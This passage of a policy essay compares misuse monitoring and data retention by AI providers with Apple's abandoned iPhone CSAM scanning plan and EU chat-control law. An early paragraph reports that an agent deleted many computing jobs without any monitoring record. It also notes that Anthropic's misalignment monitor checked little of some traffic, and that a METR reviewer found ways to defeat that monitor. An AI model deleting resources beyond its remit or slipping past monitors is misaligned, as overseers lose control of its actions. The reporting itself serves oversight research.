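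Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, all the misuse that Anthropic found involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which its 30-day rule doesn't cover and for which eligible customers could still have ZDR. Anthropic could reply that Fable's safeguards were working, or that the rule was a precaution for a stronger model that criminals had had only a few months to try. Both may be true. The company also can't easily find misuse in traffic it doesn't keep, so a lack of known cases among ZDR customers would be poor evidence that they are harmless. Still, the cases show that Anthropic could catch serious attackers without a rule that covered every customer.

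Outside reviewers have mostly examined a different system, which monitors Anthropic's own use of its models for signs of misalignment, meaning behavior its developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part of the August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no redactions.

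The figures ai.rud.is takes from the report help explain these doubts. One of Anthropic's monitors checked a quarter of the riskier actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. The cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in that other traffic. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. In another incident, an agent deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs had disappeared, and it had no monitoring record explaining why.

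A company can keep data for months without checking it, as happened on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors used Claude with its blocking filters for biological weapons switched off. The same setting stopped the system from logging flags, so nobody reviewed conversations that should have raised one. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the stored transcripts from about 133 million exchanges, which it could not have done without keeping them. Leaving aside authorized testers, the classifier flagged 62, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned only from an outside tip that a few contractors on the same platforms had obtained an API key and used models they weren't supposed to have. Customer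 traffic may get closer attention, since automated systems assess the retained data by default.

In their announcements about retention, the companies leave out the numbers that matter most for personal agents. They don't say how many attackers live classifiers would have missed, how much time usually passes between a first harmful request and its detection, or how often the decisive evidence was in retrieved content rather than in a user's instructions or an agent's actions. Anthropic gives no evidence that keeping data for 30 days works much better than keeping it for seven.

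Anthropic could learn much of this from cases it has already closed, since it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. It could rerun its detectors on the records of confirmed attackers, using one day of data, then seven, then 30, and repeat each run without the retrieved content. If the detectors caught nearly as many attackers without that content, the company would have little safety reason to keep Ruth's letter. However, the test would leave out attackers Anthropic never caught, so it could underestimate the value of keeping more data. METR may be able to request such a test. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments.

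## What was the client-side scanning dispute about?

OpenAI's plan to let software compare users' requests while its staff learn very little resembles one Apple announced in August 2021. Apple wanted iPhones to check their owners' photos for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), using cryptography to prevent the company from seeing any picture until it had many matches. Apple abandoned the plan 16 months later, after a dispute that produced detailed technical arguments for and against automated searches of private data.

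Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption, and reporting matches. Companies had long run similar checks on their servers, a practice that *Outside Looking In* (2022), a study of moderation on encrypted services, calls server-side scanning. Those checks stop working when a service adopts end-to-end encryption. Police and intelligence agencies have sought ways around encryption for decades, and *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) counts client-side scanning among the latest.

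### How Apple's plan worked

Apple's check would have covered only photos that an iPhone was uploading to iCloud Photos, Apple's storage service. If a user had switched iCloud Photos off, the phone would not have checked any photos.

Before each upload, the phone would compute a hash of the photo, a short number that serves as its fingerprint. Comparing this hash with a list of hashes of known illegal files is called hash matching. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel, so Apple designed NeuralHash, which stays the same when someone crops a picture, shrinks it or turns it black and white. NeuralHash could only recognize copies of pictures on the list and couldn't analyze what a new picture showed, so it would have missed a photo of abuse that nobody had yet reported.

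Apple could not legally hold the illegal pictures, so it relied on child-safety organizations for the list. The main one in the United States is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Apple would encrypt the list and build it into the phone's operating system.

The phone would then compare Martin's photo with the list without learning the result. Apple used private set intersection, a technique that finds the entries two lists share without revealing the others. Martin's phone would do half the calculation and pack the encrypted result into a "safety voucher", along with a low-resolution copy of the photo. It would send the voucher to Apple with the upload, and Apple's servers would finish the calculation.

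Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that Apple's version of the technique would reveal matches only above a threshold, so Apple could not open a voucher after a single match. Each match would give Apple one share of a key. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into 1,000 shares with a threshold of ten, where any ten shares reveal the secret but nine reveal nothing. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches below the threshold.

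In a security review that month, Apple (2021) said it expected to start with a threshold of 30 images. Above that number, its servers could open only the matching vouchers. They would test the low-resolution copies with a second fingerprint, to catch harmless pictures altered to fool NeuralHash. An Apple employee would then look at the copies. If they showed child abuse, the employee would close the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could appeal to get the account back.

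Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not CSAM and found three false positives (innocent photos that were flagged). It found none in a separate test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be cautious, Apple assumed one error per million photos, about 33 times the rate in the first test, and promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any account would stay below one in a trillion.

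The threshold makes that promise plausible. If Martin has 20,000 photos, an error rate of one per million gives him about a 2% chance of at least one false match. A system that acted on a single match would therefore flag about one in 50 innocent people with libraries that size. But if errors are independent, he would need almost six million photos before his chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion. This calculation covers only accidental matches, not pictures that someone deliberately makes to match. The threshold also means that the system would not have flagged an offender with 20 known images.

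### Apple's retreat

Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quickly warned that governments could use the system for mass surveillance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). Apple responded with more detail and a stricter rule, under which the list would include a fingerprint only if child-safety organizations under at least two governments had each supplied it. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* describes this as a change from relying on NCMEC alone. Apple also promised to refuse any request to add other kinds of content.

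Researchers soon found weaknesses in the fingerprints. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), outsiders extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhones in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of its publication, people had made harmless pictures that matched the fingerprints of other images. Research on similar fingerprints had also shown that slight changes to a picture could prevent a match. Apple postponed the launch, and Abelson and colleagues praised it for that and for publishing its design. Two years later, *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) still described avoiding these weaknesses without human checks or secrets kept on a server as an open research problem.

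Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. Cult of Mac quotes its explanation: "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data." In August 2023, Sarah Gardner, who runs a child-safety campaign called the Heat Initiative, wrote to Apple that it had "quietly killed" a plan that could have removed millions of abuse images from iCloud.

In its reply, Apple (2023) said it could not carry out the plan without endangering its users' security and privacy. It argued that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new openings. Searching for one kind of content could also lead to searches of messages, text and audio, and other governments could demand searches of their own. Apple also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political or religious activity. In 2021, it had answered that question with audits, a list that was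 the same worldwide and a promise to refuse demands to expand the scanning. Apple didn't explain in the letter why it no longer considered those answers sufficient.

Apple's other reason was that scanning elsewhere had caught innocent parents who shared ordinary pictures of their babies. This is a serious problem, but it applies more to classifiers, which can flag new pictures, than to Apple's design. A parent's new photos would be very unlikely to match a list of known images even once, let alone 30 times.

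### The case for scanning

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson made the most detailed case for continuing to work on client-side scanning. Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. They said they were not setting out government policy.

In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) first describe the harm abuse does to children, which can include lifelong illness. They cite research in which as many as 49% of adult survivors in treatment had harmed themselves. Victims suffer again each time someone shares a picture of their abuse. NCMEC received 29.4 million reports from technology companies in 2021, but the total is a poor measure of the number of abusers because many reports concerned people who had shared an image in outrage or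 as a bad joke. Levy and Robinson therefore look at what happened to the reports that reached Britain. The National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from companies that year and sent 20,038 on to police forces and its own teams. British police made more than 6,500 arrests or voluntary interviews and protected more than 8,700 children as a result of companies' reports.

These figures show that companies' reports protect many children, but not how much of that protection would be lost with encryption or how much scanning on phones would restore. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that they can't link individual reports to convictions, because a report may start an investigation or only add to one. Abelson and colleagues had asked the authorities for figures on what happens to such reports, and these are a partial answer.

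Levy and Robinson also argue that people shouldn't judge client-side scanning by one design. A phone that does all the matching itself keeps the user's pictures private unless there is a match, but it must hold the list it checks them against, which offenders might extract and study. If the phone sends fingerprints to a server instead, the list is safer, but the server may learn which pictures people are sending. If several servers split the calculation, no single server can see the picture or its fingerprint, but messages are slower.

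Another design reports nothing to anyone unless the user agrees. In one example, a language model on a child's phone detects that a conversation looks like grooming, an adult's attempt to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. It warns the child and suggests reporting the conversation. An abuser can disable scanning by tampering with his own phone, which is one of its main weaknesses, but he can't easily tamper with the child's phone.

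Abelson and 13 co-authors, including the cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, concluded that no design for client-side scanning could give police substantial benefits without unduly endangering law-abiding people. Their reasons were that scanning makes encryption pointless, that the list of material to search for can be changed in secret, that the scanner gives attackers a new target, and that governments will press to widen the search. Nine months later, Levy and Robinson found "no reason why client side scanning techniques cannot be implemented safely" in many situations.

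### Does scanning make encryption moot?

Client-side scanning searches a message on the sender's phone before the message is encrypted. The encryption still works, but Abelson and colleagues argue that it no longer keeps targeted content from the authorities. They call the scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed" and want the law to treat it like wiretapping. Police in the United States need a court's permission for a wiretap, and the average wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, so they have to choose whom to tap. Scanning searches everyone's phone without suspicion and at little cost per person. It could also reach notes and pictures that the owner never meant to send.

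Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023) point out in *When PETs misbehave* that a scan reveals something even when it finds nothing. If the system works, the authorities can infer from the absence of a report that a phone probably holds nothing on the list. Under Apple's plan this would have been a small disclosure, since Apple would have learned only that most people had not reached the threshold. But it would have learned whether each user of iCloud Photos had reached it, without a warrant for any of them.

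Levy and Robinson reply that a popular messaging service is a set of practical compromises and that critics shouldn't judge it like a textbook cryptographic system. They say scanning also benefits users because it can spare them unwanted abuse images. They point out that antivirus and fraud-detection software already inspects devices and sometimes incriminates their users. They also cite a survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries, in which more than 75% considered detecting child abuse on a platform at least as important as personal privacy.

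The survey is weak evidence for scanning phones, because people may support detection on a platform and still object to a search of their own device. The antivirus comparison is only partly convincing, since people usually install antivirus software to protect themselves. The objection to searching people's devices is much stronger against scanning in an app like WhatsApp, where the company has promised that it can't read the messages, than against Apple's plan. In 2021 Apple still held the keys to photos in iCloud, so it could have scanned them on its servers, and its plan wouldn't have removed anyone's encryption.

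### Who controls the list?

Martin can't inspect a list of illegal pictures to make sure it contains nothing else, and neither could Apple. Abelson and colleagues argue that a government could order the people who keep the list to add a photo of a protest or a religious leader, and that a criminal or a foreign spy could bribe them or hack their computers. Phones would then search for the new picture, and their owners would have no way to know.

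Apple's two-government rule makes this harder, but allied governments could cooperate. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same fingerprints. They also doubt that Apple could always keep its promise to refuse. Apple had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centers controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

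Apple replied that a false entry would achieve little on its own, because its reviewers would see that the matching pictures did not show child abuse and would not report them. A government would have to corrupt the reviewers as well as the list. The review is a good safeguard against a secret change by a list keeper, but a weaker one against a government that can pressure Apple itself.

Levy and Robinson assume that at least one person who manages the lists of known abuse pictures has a sexual interest in children, so a threat could come from inside a child-safety organization. They propose that such organizations around the world agree on a single list and publish a short number calculated from all its entries. If anyone added or removed a picture, the number would change, and any search that used the altered list would fail. This would prove only that everyone was using the same list,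 so the organizations would also inspect samples of one another's pictures to confirm that they showed child abuse. Current law is an obstacle to these inspections, but Levy and Robinson think governments could change it fairly easily.

Apple had planned similar measures, including a published number for each version of its list and outside audits. These would make it much harder to change the list secretly, though an auditor who checks only samples could still miss a few false entries. They would not stop a government from openly passing a law that adds a new category to the list.

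### A new target on every phone

A scanner adds software that has to read private files, and more software means more bugs. Phones are relatively secure because they normally stop one app from reading another's data. Abelson and colleagues warn that a scanner could weaken this separation and give hackers, foreign governments or a controlling partner a new way to access private data. Attackers could also target the scanner's update system, since taking it over would let them reach every phone at once.

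Abelson and colleagues' main example is Green Dam, software that China required on new PCs from 2009. The government promoted it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them. A bug let any website a user visited take control of the computer. Abelson and colleagues accept that Apple's design made this kind of failure much less likely, because its scanner did not have free access to the whole phone.

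Levy and Robinson agree that carelessly written scanning code could expose users, but they don't think such code is unusually dangerous. The company that makes an app would write and update the scanner along with the rest of the app, and antivirus programs already have deeper access to people's devices. This is a reasonable answer for a company that maintains its software well, but it is less reassuring for owners of older Android phones, many of which no longer get security updates from their makers.

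An attacker could also use the scanner against someone by sending them harmless pictures that match the list. Levy and Robinson point out that a company moderator and then NCMEC usually look at a matching picture before the police decide whether to act. They know of no real attack on such fingerprints in more than a decade of widespread use. But companies ran those systems on their own servers, where attackers couldn't take the software apart as they did with NeuralHash. The human checks should protect an innocent person from prosecution, but only after strangers have looked at private pictures.

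### Will governments ask for more?

Abelson and colleagues think that once scanners are on every phone, governments will find other uses for them. New pictures could be added to the list, and a software update could extend the search to text or video. European officials had already discussed scanning for terrorism and organized crime as well as child abuse. Europol, the European Union's police agency, was using a list of about 5,000 words to search text for mentions of drugs and guns. If everyone's phone were searched with such a list, many hunters, gun collectors and novelists would be flagged.

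Levy and Robinson call this risk "mission creep" and rely mainly on their audited list to contain it. Where technical fixes fall short, they want an informed democratic debate. But their own proposals go well beyond matching known pictures. They suggest software that detects nudity and language models that check conversations for signs of grooming. These proposals are reasonable, since picture matching can't detect grooming and most of the tools would warn the child without reporting anyone. Still, two careful authors who wanted only to protect children proposed that phones scan text as well as match images. This makes the prediction of Abelson and colleagues more believable, because people can expand a scanner one sensible step at a time without bad intent.

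The expansion of scanning to other purposes is still a prediction, and a law could limit scanning to one purpose. Abelson and colleagues fear that the law would then be the only protection left, which they call "a very dangerous place to be". The strength of their concern depends partly on whether older scanning systems were used only for their original purpose.

### Where the two sides agree

The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that scanners will make mistakes and that determined offenders will evade some scanners. Both see a danger in a list that no outsider can check, and both want independent audits. They also agree that governments should not write the code that runs on people's phones. Abelson and colleagues say no government could prove such code safe, and Levy and Robinson say no competent, responsible government would ask for it.

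Neither side wants a match to go straight to the police, and both want public testing. Abelson and colleagues say the testing must happen before any government considers making scanning compulsory. Levy and Robinson want a common method for measuring the benefits and harms of each design on a real service.

There is some common ground on warnings that stay on the phone. Apple kept Communication Safety, which warns children about nude pictures they receive or are about to send. By 2023, it was on by default for children's accounts, and Apple received none of the pictures. Levy and Robinson propose similar warnings. Abelson and colleagues are more cautious because an alert to a parent could reveal that a child is gay. Their analysis covers scanners that notify only the user or a parent, as well as those that notify the police.

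The remaining disagreement is largely about how much proof companies should have before they install a scanner on everyone's phone. Levy and Robinson think companies can probably manage the privacy risks in most cases, but they only propose fixes and leave the full security analysis of any particular system to later work. Abelson and colleagues would not install a scanner on that basis, because a mistake could affect everyone who owns a phone.

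## Did scanning systems grow beyond their first purpose?

Some scanning systems did grow beyond their first purpose, but mostly openly, and often less than critics had feared. Scope creep is the use of a monitoring system, or the data it keeps, for purposes beyond the one that justified it. It takes four main forms. A company may search for new categories of material, such as terrorist videos as well as child abuse. The data may go to new recipients, such as the police or the company's opponents in a lawsuit. A court or parliament may make a voluntary check compulsory. Or lawmakers may renew a temporary power so many times that it becomes effectively permanent.

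A system can grow in one of these ways and stay the same in the others. It also matters whether anyone widened the system or only asked to. Abelson and colleagues predicted that governments would find more uses for scanners on phones, but Apple withdrew its scanner before launch, and nobody knows what governments would have done with it. So the evidence comes from older systems that ran on companies' networks and servers.

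### From child abuse images to pirated films

In 2004 British Telecom (BT) began using a filter known as Cleanfeed to stop its customers from opening web pages that showed child sexual abuse, though no law required it to. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that takes reports of such pages, supplied the list of addresses to block. Cleanfeed first checked whether a customer's request was going to a server that hosted any listed page. It let almost all requests through and sent the rest to a second machine, which compared the full address of the page with the list. This allowed BT to block one page on a large website without blocking the others.

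Six Hollywood studios later asked the High Court in London to make BT block Newzbin2, a members' site that helped people find pirated films. An earlier version of the site had closed after the studios won a case against it, but it had reopened abroad. In *Twentieth Century Fox v British Telecommunications*, decided in July 2011, Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios, partly because BT already had a suitable system that it used for another purpose. BT accepted that the blocking was technically feasible and did not argue that it would cost too much. An order in October required BT to use the Cleanfeed technology to block Newzbin2 and any other address that the studios identified as existing mainly to give access to it.

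BT had warned that more claims would follow. The judge agreed that this was likely but didn't consider it a reason to refuse the order. In 2012 the High Court ordered BT and other large internet providers to block The Pirate Bay. In 2014 the same judge extended blocking to websites that sold counterfeit watches and jewelry, in a case brought by the owner of Cartier. No statute specifically provided for such orders in trademark cases, so he relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions.

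Cleanfeed therefore came to block a new category of material, and to do so under a court order. This intruded little on privacy, because the filter checked requests for web pages, not private messages, and the studios did not learn who had tried to visit Newzbin2. But the judge's reasoning could apply to more intrusive systems. A company that has already built and paid for a tool will find it hard to convince a court that a second use would be impractical. An AI provider whose classifiers already check what an agent fetches from a mailbox might face the same difficulty.

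### From child abuse to terrorism

Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed the hash-matching tool PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of known CSAM. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would also use hashes (digital fingerprints) to find terrorist content. Each company would share hashes of terrorist images and recruitment videos it had removed, so the others could look for copies. They promised to share no personal data and said that matches would not be removed automatically and that each company would apply its own rules.

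The companies' new organization, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, took over the database and later expanded its scope. The database first focused on groups on the United Nations' sanctions list, which left a gap when a gunman without the backing of such a group livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The forum then began including videos that attackers film themselves, and in 2021 it announced that it would add attackers' manifestos and some other documents.

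Each of these additions had a good reason, but the new categories are harder to judge than the original one. A picture of child sexual abuse is illegal almost everywhere, whoever shares it, but a terrorist video may be propaganda when a supporter posts it and evidence or news when a journalist does. The video's fingerprint is the same in both cases, so a match reveals less about the person who shared it.

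Since June 2022, the European Union's Regulation 2021/784 has legally required companies to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. If terrorists have repeatedly used a company's service, authorities can also require the company to take further measures, but they can't force it to use automated tools. The regulation covers material that companies make available to the public. Its preamble excludes email and private messaging, so this expansion did not reach private correspondence.

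### What Europol asked for

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed permanent rules that would let authorities order companies to search for child sexual abuse. A new EU Centre would receive the companies' reports, set aside those that were clearly unfounded and pass the rest to Europol and national police.

Two months later, senior Europol officials met the Commission department responsible for the proposal. According to minutes that the journalism network BIRN obtained and reported on in September 2023, Europol wanted all the data and objected to any filtering by the Centre. Its officials argued that even an innocent image might contain something useful to the police one day. They also suggested that detection would help with other kinds of crime. The Commission's officials replied that Europol should be realistic, given how sensitive the proposal was.

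Europol asked for new categories and wider use of the data before the system existed. The minutes are good evidence that a police agency will press for more, as Abelson and colleagues predicted, but not that it will get what it asks for. Lawmakers have still not adopted the permanent rules. If they had accepted Europol's argument about innocent images, the police would have had a reason to keep false positives instead of deleting them.

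### How a copyright case reached ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in federal court in New York. They argued that some users had made ChatGPT reproduce their articles and that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep, until further notice, all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

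Under the order, OpenAI had to keep deleted chats from its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans beyond the usual 30 days, including those from people with no connection to the dispute. It stored them separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June. The duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

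In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million randomly chosen chats after removing details that identified users. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges thought users were protected enough by the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could read the chats.

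People outside OpenAI gained access to chats for a purpose that users had never considered. This expanded the use of the data, not the scope of any search, and OpenAI didn't choose it. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so OpenAI's ordinary retention had been enough to make these chats available to the court. The order did not apply to business customers with zero data retention, whose chats OpenAI had never stored.

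A similar order could cover what an agent writes about the people in its user's mailbox. Even if OpenAI removed Ruth's name from Martin's chat, the record would still describe a woman who once had depression and who had an operation shortly before traveling to Lisbon with her brother. A publisher's lawyer would probably have no interest in her, but a relative who saw the text might recognize her immediately.

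### Europe's temporary exemption

By late 2020, some companies that offered webmail and messaging in Europe, including large American ones, were already searching for child abuse material. On December 21 of that year, a new legal definition brought their services under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, so they needed an exemption to keep searching. Lawmakers passed one in July 2021 and set it to expire in August 2024, by which time they hoped to have permanent rules.

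From its start in 2021, the European exemption let companies search for known images, new images that were not on any list, and grooming. The current dispute is therefore about whether to keep the searches for new images and grooming. Dropping them would make the system narrower than it was in 2021.

The permanent rules were not ready in time. In February 2024 negotiators agreed to extend the exemption to April 3, 2026, as the news service Agence Europe reported. In December 2025 the Commission asked for another two years.

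This time Parliament resisted, voting 458 to 103 on March 11, 2026, for a shorter and narrower extension, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Under its version, companies could have searched freely only for known material, and for new images or grooming only after a user, a trusted organization or an authority had reported a specific case. It would have excluded end-to-end encrypted messages and ended the exemption in August 2027.

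National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, wanted the Commission's version unchanged. Talks collapsed on March 16, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later, the European Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228. Patrick Breyer, a former member of Parliament who campaigns against scanning, wrote that a related proposal to let software assess unknown material failed by a single vote. Tsai quotes him in a later update to *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025).

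The temporary exemption lapsed on schedule after April 3, but some companies that had used it kept scanning. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, calls this illegal and links to a Google statement about its continued commitment to child safety. Supporters of scanning read the law similarly. The conservative EPP Group complains in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that the lapse had "legally barred" platforms from voluntarily reporting abuse material.

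The exemption returned to Parliament in July, when the Council adopted its own text and sent it for a second reading, where the EU treaties make rejection harder. In March, opponents had defeated the extension with 311 votes because they needed only a simple majority of those voting. This time they needed a majority of all 720 members, or 361 votes. Cyprus Mail's *Only one Cyprus MEP votes against controls on chat platforms* (2026) calls the procedures "Byzantine-like".

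On July 9, Parliament adopted a few of the 31 amendments it had received, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). The most important one excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. The governments accepted the amended text on July 23, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. According to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026), France supported the text so that reporting could resume, but called the wording on encryption "very broad" and insisted that the permanent rules were a separate matter.

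Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), applies until April 3, 2028. It again allows searches for known and new abuse images and for grooming, for the "sole purpose" of fighting child sexual abuse. A person must confirm a new image or a suspected case of grooming before the company reports it. Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse, but it must not be able to work out what the conversation is about.

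The regulation also limits what companies do with the data afterward. They may store suspected abuse content only to report it, block the account, make a fingerprint of a confirmed image, handle appeals or answer official requests about child abuse offenses, and for no more than 12 months. These limits are tighter than the AI providers' own terms. Anthropic, for example, may keep a flagged chat for two years. The regulation also requires companies to publish their error rates every year.

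Lawmakers first expected to need the exemption for three years, but it will have lasted more than six, apart from a gap of less than four months. It still covers only child sexual abuse, companies still choose whether to use it, and it now applies to encrypted messages more narrowly than in 2021. People who warned that a temporary power would become lasting have been largely right so far, but a prediction that these rules would soon cover drugs or terrorism would have been wrong.

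### The fight over permanent rules

Besides changing the duration, the Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities compel companies to search, even in encrypted messages. Searching encrypted messages would in practice have required client-side scanning. In 2023 Parliament agreed to compulsory searches, but only with a court order and against suspects, and it rejected scanning of encrypted messages. The governments did not agree on a position until November 26, 2025, when they dropped compulsory searches and proposed making the voluntary ones permanent. Agence Europe's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse* reports that Magnus Brunner, the commissioner in charge, was disappointed.

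The three institutions began negotiating on December 9, 2025. By late May 2026 they had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, which Meister expected would also rule out client-side scanning. On June 29 they settled almost everything except detection, according to Tar's *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (2026).

Disagreement over detection also blocked a deal on September 29. Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings until the end of the year, had proposed that companies draw up "search plans" before scanning private content. These plans would apparently describe a company's technology and its protections against mistakes (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). Even Germany's negotiators were unsure what the term meant. A plan could have covered certain parts of a service or, "where possible", individual users. The governments feared that searches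 limited to individual suspects would find less abuse than companies find now. Ireland also had no mandate to accept Parliament's model of targeted orders for private messages, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a campaigner's summary of the Council's own report.

EU governments disagree about what companies should search for. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable of November 18, at least nine countries want companies to be allowed to search for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some want known images only. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarizes the cable and adds that France and Hungary treat grooming as a red line. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images in specific users' accounts, with prior approval by a judge.

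All the rules and positions in the table allow some kind of search for known images.

| Rules or position | Who decides on a search | New images and grooming | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption of 2021 | Companies | Allowed | Not expressly excluded |
| Commission's proposal, 2022 | Authorities, by order | Included | Included |
| Parliament on the temporary rules, March 2026 | Companies | Only after a specific report | Excluded |
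| Regulation 2026/1881 | Companies | Allowed; a person confirms before reporting | Excluded |
| At least nine governments, November 2026 | Companies | Allowed | Provisionally excluded |
| Parliament on the permanent rules, November 2026 | A judge, for specific users | Not allowed | Provisionally excluded |

The best argument for scanning for new images is that they may show a child who is being abused now, whereas a known image may be many years old. Grooming comes before much of the abuse, so detecting it could prevent harm altogether. But a list of fingerprints can't detect new images or grooming, so companies need classifiers, which wrongly flag innocent people more often. However carefully it is drafted, a rule limited to known images would protect ordinary correspondence much better but miss some of the children in the most immediate danger.

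The negotiations became more hostile in November. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Ireland considered approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups instead of Parliament's negotiators, whose positions had hardened. Ireland denied contacting the leaders. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, told Rudl that Parliament would not yield because a law allowing mass surveillance would not survive in court.

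The dispute then returned to encryption. On December 1 the French outlet Contexte published a leaked Irish proposal. According to the German journalist Markus Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026), the German Bar Association warned that the proposal would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, and that companies might then be able to scan on users' devices. Reuter adds that negotiators were also discussing a deal that would combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader compulsory orders. Also on December 1, Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) publicized an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, signed by nearly 600 scientists.

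The governments' ambassadors met on December 2 to discuss their mandate, and the negotiators plan to finish on December 8. If they fail, the temporary regulation will continue until April 2028. The negotiators could still drop the provisional exclusion of encrypted messages within days, even though it has held since May and both Parliament and the governments had earlier rejected scanning such messages.

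### What kept systems to their purpose

A company's intentions gave little protection once someone else could give it orders. BT built Cleanfeed only to block child abuse material, and it opposed the studios in court but lost. OpenAI opposed both orders about its logs and also lost. In 2021 Apple promised to refuse any government request to add other material. That promise may have been sincere, but neither BT nor OpenAI could simply refuse the orders it received.

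Who controlled the list mattered more. The IWF's list remained limited to child sexual abuse even after the courts had put BT's filter to other uses. The studios' blocks came from separate court orders, so nobody needed the IWF to add pirated films, and it had no reason to. A list with an independent keeper and a narrow subject can evidently stay narrow for more than 20 years, even when the filter that uses it is also used to block other material.

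Limits written into law also worked fairly well. Lawmakers limited the European exemption to child sexual abuse in 2021, and five years later they had not added another crime. To do so, they would have had to pass an amendment in public, against organized opposition. But legal limits also need enforcement, since some companies kept scanning in the spring of 2026 after their permission had expired.

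Expiry dates forced lawmakers to vote on the exemption again, though they did not end it for long. Without the April 2026 deadline, Parliament would have had much less power to demand the exclusion of encrypted messages. The Council's plan for permanent rules would remove that opportunity. An expiring law lapses unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, but those who want to narrow a permanent law must persuade the Commission to propose an amendment before lawmakers can vote on the change.

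The most dependable protection was not storing the data. The New York court could obtain chats that OpenAI had stored, but not those of zero-retention customers, which OpenAI had never kept. A court can order a company to start keeping data, as Wang did, but the order can't recover data the company no longer has.

These cases can't show how often scanning systems expand, because critics collect examples of growth and few people write about a list that has stayed the same for years. A secret expansion, which Abelson and colleagues feared most, might also never come to light. The expansions described here all happened in public, through judgments, announcements and laws, and their opponents had a chance to object to most of them.

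Misuse monitoring of AI agents has few of the limits that kept earlier scanning systems to their first purpose. Each provider defines misuse in its own usage policy and can add a category without asking a parliament or an outside list keeper. It can also change what happens after a flag, as OpenAI did with its threshold for reporting users to the police. None of these policies has an expiry date that would require the provider to justify renewing it.

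## Is monitoring an agent like scanning a phone?

Checking the mail that an agent fetches is a lot like scanning a phone, and in some ways worse, while checking what the user tells the agent to do has little in common with it. The table compares Apple's abandoned plan to scan iPhone photos with misuse monitoring of an agent that runs on its provider's servers and can open a mailbox.

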